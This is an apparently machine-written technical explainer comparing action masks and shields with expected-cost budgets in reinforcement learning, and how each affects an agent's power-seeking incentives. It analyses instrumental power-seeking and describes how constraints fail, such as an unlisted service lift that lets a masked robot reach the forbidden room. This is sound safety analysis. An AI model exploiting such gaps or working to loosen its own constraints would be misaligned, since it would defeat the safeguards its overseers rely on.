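# Forbidding an AI agent's actions outright or giving it a cost budget: how each constraint affects its incentives to gain power

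## The two kinds of constraint and what power means here

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. An agent that can earn more reward by taking a dangerous shortcut will take it, so designers add constraints. They can forbid certain actions outright, or they can leave every action available, assign a cost to the unwanted ones, and limit the cost the agent may incur on average.

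The choice between the two constraints matters for power-seeking as well as for accidents. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that agents with very different goals would all have reason to gain power (to stay switched on, acquire resources, keep options open), because these things help with almost any goal. A constraint changes those reasons by changing which options an agent has and what they are worth to it. Working out how requires a model of the agent, an exact definition of "power", and a case small enough to count by hand.

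### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a delivery robot in a hospital, a state might record its position, its battery charge and whether it holds a parcel. The robot can move, wait or open a door, and it receives a reward for delivering the parcel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A tally of past damage therefore affects the model only if the designer includes it in the state, which will be important for cost budgets.

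A policy is a rule that fixes, for every state, which action to take or with what probability to take each one. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the discounted total it earns on average,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big],$$

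where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a run that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats from any state.

A policy's value can also be calculated from where the agent spends its time, and most of the theory of power uses this method. The visit distribution of a policy lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. For example, if a robot leaves its starting point at once and parks in its dock for good, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ it spends 1 unit of time at the start and 9 at the dock. The total is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, as it is for every policy. If rewards attach to states, the value of a policy is the sum of each state's reward times the time spent there. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value under any such reward, and the set of visit distributions that an agent can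 produce from a state is a precise version of "the options it has there". Kushwaha and colleagues count visits to pairs of state and action instead (rescaled to add up to 1), which is the version to use when a cost attaches to what the agent does rather than where it is.

### A closed room and a damage allowance

Suppose the hospital has a drug storeroom that the robot must never enter. The designer can impose a mask, a rule that removes certain actions from the robot's options in certain states instead of penalizing them. Here the mask removes the action of driving through the storeroom door. If the designer computes the mask from a model of the building, it can also keep the robot off a polished ramp from which it might accidentally slide through the door. A mask that looks ahead in this way is called a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses shielding alongside two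 other families of methods, one that reshapes the reward to encourage safe behaviour and one that adds a separate cost function.

Now suppose the designer wants to limit scraped door frames without banning doorways. The designer charges a cost of 1 per scrape and allows an average of one scrape a day. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises its task reward, the reward for the job itself, while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. Because the budget limits only the average, a robot that scrapes nothing for nine days and then makes ten scrapes on the tenth meets it exactly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical, because it bounds the average over many episodes but does not prohibit any single violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement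 Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that an expected-cost cap is weaker than a safety condition that must hold at every time step. The cap also differs from a limit on the probability of ever leaving the safe states. A designer who wants the budget to hold on every run needs a stricter, per-run cap.

The right kind of constraint depends on the harm. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit. Exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware, so limiting the average isn't enough. For wear, fuel or scraped paint, the average is roughly what the owner cares about.

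### Power as average optimal value

The definition of power used from here on comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from a view found in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP a goal is a reward function $R$, and how well an agent can do by that goal from state $s$ is the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$. So they average the optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two corrections:

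$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next, so that reward is no sign of control over the future. The total reward grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the factor in front turns it into something like an average per step. Power in a state is then how well the agent does per step, from the next step onwards, if it starts in that state and perfectly pursues a goal drawn at random, averaged over many such goals.

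The paper illustrates the measure with small cases in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end has power 1/2, since the agent can only collect that one state's reward. A state where the agent can stay forever, or move to one other state and stay there, has power 2/3. If the agent must instead return after each visit to the other state, power is below 2/3 and approaches 7/12 as future reward comes to count as much as present reward. The measure therefore depends on how well the agent can use the states it reaches, as well as on how many there are. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

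This measure of power describes only the agent's own options, so a robot alone on the moon could have plenty of it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent that puts itself in a good position to reach its goals may be getting ready to help humanity, save whales or drink green tea, and that whether its success would come at anyone's expense depends on those goals. That seems right, so a calculated increase in power is a reason to look at what the extra options are, but does not by itself establish danger.

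### An example with seven outcomes

The following example is small enough to solve completely, and the arithmetic is worked out here. An agent starts with three choices. "Stop" leads directly to one final outcome. "Ordinary" leads to a junction where the agent can pick between two final outcomes. "Forbidden" leads to a junction with four final outcomes and has a cost of 1, while the other two choices have a cost of 0. Final outcomes are permanent. For the robot, the three choices correspond to parking for the night, taking the public corridor to one of two wards, and going through the closed door to one of four.

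Each of the seven final outcomes has a value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent gets no other reward, and the example ignores discounting. The agent knows all seven values before it moves. The randomness represents an observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants.

| Choice at the start | Final outcomes | Cost | Power after the choice | Share of cases where it is best |
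|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Forbidden | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 4/7 |

The power column follows from a standard fact about maxima. The best of $n$ uniform draws lies below $x$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $x^n$. Its expected value is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = 1-\frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With one, two and four outcomes that gives 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the agent at the start, with all seven still open, has power 7/8. Returns diminish quickly. Going from one outcome to two adds 1/6, while going from two to four adds only 2/15. (These figures for the stop state and the two junctions hold at any discount rate, because the final outcomes last for ever and the formula subtracts the reward of the present state. Discounting would disturb only the start, where "stop" pays off a step sooner than the rest.)

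The shares in the last column are easier still to calculate. The highest of the seven values is equally likely to fall on any of the seven outcomes, and four of them lie behind the forbidden choice. This holds for any distribution that favours no outcome in advance and gives ties probability zero, whereas the power figures would change if the distribution were not uniform. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies choices of this form, finite trees with randomly generated utilities over the final outcomes, and also requires that no outcome be favoured in advance. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The junction with four outcomes also offers more power than the junction with two by this standard, provided the outcomes are allowed to swap labels.

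The two columns rank the choices alike here, but they can differ in other environments, because an optimal agent in these models takes power only when that serves its goal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Yet the action leading to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for most goals it is a detour.

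Power averages over the goals an agent might have, whereas a cost budget applies to one agent with one goal and averages over its runs. Once its goal is fixed, an unconstrained agent in the example either always takes the forbidden choice or never does, so its expected cost is 1 or 0. The 4/7 in the table is the fraction of goals for which the agent always takes it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that this measure of power confuses control with luck, because a state that yields high reward whatever the agent does scores high. If the stop outcome were always worth 0.9, "stop" would indeed have more power than "forbidden" while offering no choice. The example avoids this by giving every outcome's value the same distribution. An agent with no choice then averages 1/2 wherever it ends up, so the excess over 1/2 (1/6 at the ordinary junction, 3/10 at the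 forbidden one) comes entirely from having a choice.

Thorstad's objection about counting is harder to answer. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in one of Turner and colleagues' environments with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. Either agents really can be lured there, in which case the danger has an easy remedy, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike, in which case their number is a poor guide to what it would do. The same objection applies to the example. Without changing anything about the robot, we could describe parking for the night as eight separate outcomes instead of one. "Stop" would then have power 8/9 and be best in 8 cases out of 14, or 4/7, the share that "forbidden" had before. The figures therefore mean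 something only if the seven outcomes differ in ways the agent might care about, and even then the absolute levels deserve little weight. A comparison that keeps the list of outcomes fixed and varies only the constraint is less vulnerable to this objection, but not immune.

A designer needs that comparison. A mask on "forbidden" removes four outcomes, but it is less clear whether it removes the pull towards power or just shifts it to the ordinary junction. How a cap on expected cost changes the same figures is even less clear. Unlike a mask, a cap also gives the agent an allowance that it may leave partly unspent. People save money because it is useful for many goals, and whether an agent has a similar reason to save its budget depends on what it can still do with the remainder. For four goals in seven, the best outcome lies behind the forbidden choice, so an agent with one of those goals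 would do better if somebody lifted the mask, raised the budget or misread the cost. Whether it has any reason to bring that about depends on whether any of its available actions can affect the constraint and whether its objective counts what happens afterwards.

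## Removing actions: how masks and shields are built

A mask starts as a list. For each state, the designer writes down which actions the agent may not take there. The program sets their probability to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again. If $m(s,a)$ is 0 for a forbidden action and 1 for any other, a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

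An untrained agent in the seven-outcome example might pick "stop", "ordinary" and "forbidden" with probability 1/3 each. With a mask on "forbidden", it picks each of the other two with probability 1/2.

Action masking is common in computer games, where the rules make most moves invalid. A neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes a program that replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before it applies softmax. In the paper's example, four actions start with probability 0.25 each. After one is masked, its probability is practically zero and the other three have 0.33 each. The masked score no longer influences the agent's behaviour, so training does not change it. Huang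 and Ontañón prove that the usual learning update is still correct for the masked policy.

A list of forbidden actions blocks only the individual steps its designer thought of. It keeps the hospital robot off the polished ramp only if the designer noticed that the ramp slopes towards the storeroom door.

### From a safety rule to a shield

A shield replaces that foresight with a computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for reinforcement learning and explains it with the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve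 must keep its setting for three seconds.

The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Its operator G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so $G(\text{level}<100)$ rules out an overflow at any time. The rule must be a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Never enter the storeroom" is a safety property, but "Deliver the parcel eventually" is not, because however long the robot has delayed, it could still deliver the parcel later. Software then converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks events and moves to an error state when they break the rule.

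The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. It can be coarse, but it has to include everything that could really happen. For the tank, the model needs only the ranges of inflow and outflow, so it can omit the unknown relation between water level and energy use.

The algorithm treats the combination of rule and abstraction as a game against the environment, and looks for the states from which the agent can keep the rule for ever. Simplified a little, it starts with all states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly discards the hopeless ones:

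$$W_0=\{\text{states that satisfy the rule}\},$$
$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\text{ some action keeps every possible next state in }W_k\}.$$

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of $W$. Every state in $W$ keeps at least one permitted action, so the agent cannot get stuck as long as the abstraction is correct.

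For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. This threshold is derived from the rules, which don't state it. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, which takes a level of 93 to 99 and a level of 94 to 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. This guarantee is relative to the abstraction. A vague abstraction allows many such environments, so the shield blocks many actions that would be harmless in reality.

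### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

A shield that corrects actions after the agent chooses them works with an agent that has already been trained, and the agent need not know about it. Using one during training is harder because the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a rejected action. The designer can punish the choice or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

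With a preemptive shield, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, in which the state also records what the shield tracks (for the tank, how long ago the valve last switched). This smaller MDP does not penalize the agent for coming close to a forbidden action. A post-posed shield also yields an ordinary MDP if its replacements follow a fixed rule, but the agent can still select a forbidden action, which then has the effect of its replacement.

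### Blocking by risk

A shield that allows only actions certain to be safe may block most of what an agent could do. On a slippery floor, for example, almost any movement has some chance of ending badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a shield that calculates the risk of each action and blocks only those that are too risky compared with the safest action available.

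Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed threshold instead. They define the risk of an action as

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from $s'$ onwards. An action is safe if its risk does not exceed the threshold.

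Their software is meant to make this usable by people without training in formal verification. It writes the model automatically for a collection of grid worlds. For any other environment, the user must write the model and a function that matches each observation to one of the model's states. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and compares it with the threshold. The result is a Boolean mask, a table of true and false values that a learning algorithm can use like the simple list above.

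They tested the shields on two grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent crosses tiles next to lava and slips north or south on them with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent away from the lava, and it reached high reward early with few falls. The unshielded agent also ended up with reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second world, a patrolling adversary tries to catch the agent. In the model, the adversary makes the worst possible moves for the agent, and the threshold is 0. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

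These tests favour shielding in one respect, because the software derives the model from the environment itself and so the model cannot be wrong. The method lists every state explicitly, which for now limits it to small state spaces.

### Why a threshold on each action is not enough

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0 it does. With a positive threshold, the limit applies to each action separately, and the risk of a whole run can exceed it. An example from Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, makes this easy to check. An agent passes through three states. In each of the first two it can move on safely or take an action that ends in disaster with probability 0.1, and in the third it faces a risk of 0.1 whatever it does. Set the threshold at 0.2. The risky action in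 the first state has risk $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$, so it passes. In the second state the same sum gives 0.19 again, so the risky action passes there too. An agent that takes both has a total risk of

$$0.1+0.9\times0.19=0.271.$$

Each calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from then on, and nothing makes it so.

An obvious fix, used by the "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues, is to add up the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest policy. If the agent's next choice would push the total over the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions. In the example the allowance is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. The first risky action uses 0.09 of it. The second would use another 0.081 and exceed the allowance, so the shield blocks it.

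But a tally of risk along one path leaves out what the agent would have done on the others. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the permitted probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. The optimistic shield counts an extra risk of 0.5 in whichever room the agent reaches, so it permits the disastrous action in both. Heck and colleagues use this case to prove that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the threshold and permit every safe policy. Their "pessimistic" shield guarantees the threshold by assuming the worst about the paths not taken, but in the coin example it permits only the harmless actions.

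Between these extremes, they build a shield from experience. It begins by permitting only the safest actions. After each run it considers the choices that it blocked, and permits one in future if even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the threshold. The order matters: if the agent tries the disastrous action in the left room first, that uses up the whole allowance and the right room stays closed. (Updating during a run instead of between runs would break the guarantee.)

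The next table gives some of their results for an agent trained for reward alone, with a threshold of 0.2. Each cell shows the probability of a bad outcome, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The relative shield limits how much riskier a choice may be than the safest action.

| Task | No shield | Only the safest actions | Relative shield | Built from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
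| Power management | 0.479 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.240 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.912 | 0.000, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% |

In two of the three tasks, the relative shield blocked nothing and missed the threshold. In the third, it met the threshold and interfered less than the shield with a guarantee, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The guarantee takes extra memory and time. On the small drone task, the experience-built shield needed about 430 megabytes and answered 700 queries a second. The shield that permits only the safest actions needed under 2 megabytes and answered 2,700 queries a second. All these shields also need a complete and correct model.

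*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the coin problem by requiring the agent to do more than choose an action. The agent must also divide its remaining "violation budget", the probability of failure it is still allowed, among the states that might come next. In the coin example, it could assign all of it to the left room and none to the right. This fixes how much risk the agent may take in each room, including the one it does not enter, which is the information that Heck and colleagues' shields lack. Under some technical conditions, every policy this shield permits is safe, and for every safe policy it permits one that does at least about as well. The drawback is that what looks like a mask now contains a budget, so questions about what an agent does with an unspent budget apply to it as well.

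### Lookahead, threshold and fallback

The designer of a probabilistic shield must choose how many steps ahead it calculates, how much risk it tolerates, and what it does when no action is safe enough. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the lookahead in five small environments, with 100 repetitions per setting and a risk threshold of 5%. One environment offers two roads of 100 steps, one safe and the other risky but with a higher reward. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, 0.0% were unsafe, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. The change was gradual in another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Extending the lookahead there from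 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, and reward from 24.61 to 1.24. A shield with a short lookahead can miss slow dangers completely, so the lookahead should cover the longest delay between a mistake and its consequence, if the designer can estimate it.

The risk threshold can be absolute or relative to the safest action. Jansen and colleagues' rule is relative and compares ratios, so if the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, however lenient the setting. Heck and colleagues found this in their benchmarks. An absolute threshold avoids this problem but can block every action in a state, whereas a relative threshold always permits the safest one.

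A shield's fallback, which applies when no action meets the safety threshold, is part of the safety design. In such a state, Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the least risky actions or, if it corrects the agent's choices afterwards, can execute a fixed action such as braking. Brorholt and colleagues permit every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. In their aircraft environment, where the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, the shield was in fallback most of the time. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, well above the 5% threshold. A designer should therefore record how often the shield uses its fallback, because frequent use makes the nominal threshold a poor guide to the actual risk.

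### How the constraint fails

Every guarantee above depends on the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) defines its guarantee to hold only when the environment conforms to the shield's assumptions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that if something happens that the model rules out, the shield has to react to situations that its game treated as unreachable. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so their game counts any such event as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on. An observation that the model rules out should therefore trigger an alarm and a separate fallback.

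Wrong probabilities are harder to notice, since no single event contradicts them. An action that fails once in a hundred attempts will show no failure in 50 trials about 60% of the time, and a shield built on the observed frequencies would then classify it as safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared such shields with cautious ones that assume the worst probabilities compatible with the data. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields built on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level while the agent still got good reward, so the reward did not reveal the problem. The cautious shields met the requirement but led to less reward, and with very little data no cautious shield existed. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield does not distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that the agent has hardly tried. Blocking a hardly tried action prevents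 further trials, so the action can stay blocked even if it is safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action on 5% of training steps.

A mask that looks only one step ahead can lead the agent into a state where every action is forbidden. In the water tank, such a mask would let the agent open the valve at level 97, because one second later the level is at most 99. The agent must then either keep the valve open, which may overflow the tank, or close it, which breaks the three-second rule, so both actions are forbidden. If the program gives all forbidden actions the same large negative score, softmax makes them equally likely and the agent acts at random. If it uses minus infinity, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) does, softmax divides zero by zero. In both cases, having no permitted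 actions is a sign that the error came at an earlier step.

Finally, a different action may have the same effect as the forbidden one. Huang and Ontañón's own mask had a harmless gap. It covered which unit the agent selected and which it attacked but not the other parts of a command, so invalid commands still got through. A gap matters more in the seven-outcome example. Suppose the public corridor has a service lift that comes out behind the storeroom door, and nobody put it on the list. With "forbidden" masked, the ordinary junction now leads to six outcomes instead of two. By the earlier formula, its power rises from 2/3 to 6/7, and "ordinary" becomes the best choice for six goals in seven. For four goals in seven the robot still ends up behind the door, just as it did without the mask. The problem would be visible only in a record of where the robot went, not in the log of blocked actions.

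A rule about places protects better than a rule about actions. A shield for "never be in the storeroom" blocks the lift as well as the door, provided its model of the building includes the lift. If the model omits the lift, the shield fails in the same way as a list of forbidden actions.

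## Capping expected cost: what a constrained Markov decision process allows

The standard reference on CMDPs is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). With task reward $r$, cost $c$ and budget $d$, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

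Both averages are taken over all the randomness in a run, which comes from the starting state, the environment's responses, and any random choices the policy makes.

### Choosing visits instead of actions

Searching for the best policy directly is awkward, because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others. The usual method is to choose the visit distribution first and work out the policy afterwards. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ the probability that a run starts in $s$. The problem becomes

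$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',$$
$$\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d.$$

The equations in the middle are the flow constraints, which require visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Without them, the solution could assign every visit to the highest-reward action, even if the agent can't reach a state where that action is available. The last line is the cost cap. Every expression is a sum of unknowns times fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In state $s$, the resulting policy takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. In states the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action.

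In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) proves that every policy, even one that depends on the full history of the run, has the same visit distribution as some policy that depends only on the current state. An agent under an expected-cost cap can therefore act optimally without tracking its accumulated cost.

*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) writes the program with visits rescaled to add up to 1 but leaves the budget unchanged. The budget should also be multiplied by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a designer who copied the program as printed would allow 100 times the intended cost. The paper mainly studies the case where the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are unknown and the algorithm has to estimate them from samples. In that case, the guarantee is that the policy earns almost the best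 possible reward, though it may slightly exceed the budget.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible visit distributions. This set is a solid with flat faces, and the deterministic policies sit at its corners. A cost cap cuts through the solid and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge. A point partway along an edge is a mixture of two deterministic policies, so the best policy may have to randomise. Szepesvári notes, citing Altman's book, that with $n$ caps some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

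Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$). On the right, the agent can only stay, which earns 1. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or cross to the right and earn 1. The constraint requires a second reward to average at least 0. Equivalently, the cost budget is 0, and the cost is 1 for crossing, $-1$ (a credit) for staying on the right, and 0 for staying on the left.

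Suppose 75% of runs start on the left. The other 25% bring in an average credit of 0.25. If the agent stays left with probability $p$, its crossings cost $0.75(1-p)$ on average, so the cap requires

$$0.75\,(1-p)\le 0.25,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Crossing earns more reward than staying left, so the best policy crosses as often as the cap allows and stays left with probability 2/3. Its average reward is 0.5. A deterministic policy must either always cross, which exceeds the cap, or never cross, which earns 0.25.

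How often the agent may cross from the left depends on where runs start. If half of them start on the left, it may cross every time, but if 90% do, it must stay left with probability 8/9, even though the left state itself is the same in both cases. A policy tuned to 75% and then used where 90% of runs start on the left would incur 0.3 in crossings against 0.1 in credits, exceeding the budget by 0.2. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary MDP, where one policy is optimal from every start. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) points out that a change in the starting distribution means solving the CMDP again, and derives bounds on how much reward the old policy could be missing. Checking whether a policy meets the cap is easier, because its expected cost is the average of its expected costs from each starting state, weighted by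 how often runs start there. A designer who has calculated those once can test any new mix of starts immediately.

Randomising may also be hard to defend. Szepesvári mentions autonomous driving, where making a decision at random raises questions of accountability. Requiring a deterministic policy avoids this, but the linear program then no longer applies. With two or more caps, even finding out whether any deterministic policy satisfies them all is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

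### What an average leaves open

Since the cap applies only to the average, a cost of 1,000 in one run in 1,000 is as acceptable as a cost of 1 in every run. The cap does limit how often such a disaster can happen. If costs are never negative, the total can reach $k$ times the budget in at most one run in $k$, by Markov's inequality.

An agent can also exceed the cost limit in a situation that rarely arises, without randomizing its own actions. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the example of someone who wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the sensible choice leaves this person broke 20% of the time. After a win, the best choice under the cap is to squander everything. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, even a winner who was broke all the time would raise the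 average only to about 21%, so the cap does not restrain the winner.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the same thing happens in half of all runs. A rover must pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has rocks with probability 1/2, and rocks cause damage that costs 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The budget is 5, and the rover has a sensor that detects whether tunnel A is rocky with 80% accuracy. Tunnel A has an expected cost of 2 if the sensor indicates no rocks and 8 if it indicates rocks. These average to 5, so the best policy under the cap is to take tunnel A whatever the sensor indicates. In half of its runs, the rover therefore enters tunnel A at an expected cost of 8, even though tunnel B is safe. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and stress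 that it comes from the way the problem is posed, so a better algorithm would not remove it. They instead apply the cap at every point of the run, to the expected cost so far plus the expected cost to come. The rover then takes tunnel B when the sensor indicates rocks.

The original behaviour may suit an owner with a large fleet and replaceable wheels, but an owner with one irreplaceable rover needs a different constraint.

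Averaging can also make a cap too strict. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy under a cap on expected frequencies may stop being optimal partway through a run. In Chong and colleagues' version of the example, an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability 1/2, it enters a branch where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it can choose a high-reward option that puts it in bad states 10% of the time. Although 10% is within the limit, the overall average would be 15%, so the agent must refuse the option because of a branch it has already avoided. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to what the agent controls.

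### Other ways to limit cost

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) considers the expected-cost cap alongside two constraints that look stricter: a limit on the probability that a run exceeds the budget, and a cap on each run's total cost that must hold with probability one. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the largest single cost in a run instead of the total, because a small total can still include one severe violation. The table, calculated for this report, applies all four constraints to three patterns of behaviour, without discounting.

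| Limit | Ten costs of 1 in every run | One cost of 6 in one run in 10 | One cost of 1,000 in one run in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total at most 5 | Forbidden (10) | Allowed (0.6) | Forbidden (10) |
| Total above 5 in at most 5% of runs | Forbidden (100%) | Forbidden (10%) | Allowed (1%) |
| Total at most 5 in every run | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No single cost above 5 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

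A limit on the probability of violation doesn't account for the size of the violation, so it is a poor choice when harms vary a lot in severity. A peak limit doesn't account for costs that accumulate over a run. The per-run cap forbids all three patterns, but it can leave the agent with no acceptable policy. This happens in Haviv's example because the branch where the agent has no choices breaks the limit by itself.

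McMahan also lists "anytime" versions, in which the running total must stay within the limit at every step. These differ from the others only if costs can be negative, because a later negative cost could then offset an earlier excess.

The expected-cost cap is popular in large part because problems that use it can be solved with a linear program. Among limits on a total, it is the only kind known to have exact solutions that are easy to compute, and only if the policy may randomise. For the other limits on a total, McMahan gives an efficient approximation that may slightly exceed the budget. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that peak limits also lack a property that penalty methods for CMDPs rely on.

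### A budget of zero is a mask

If costs are never negative, a cap of $d=0$ amounts to a mask. The expected total cost is

$$\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

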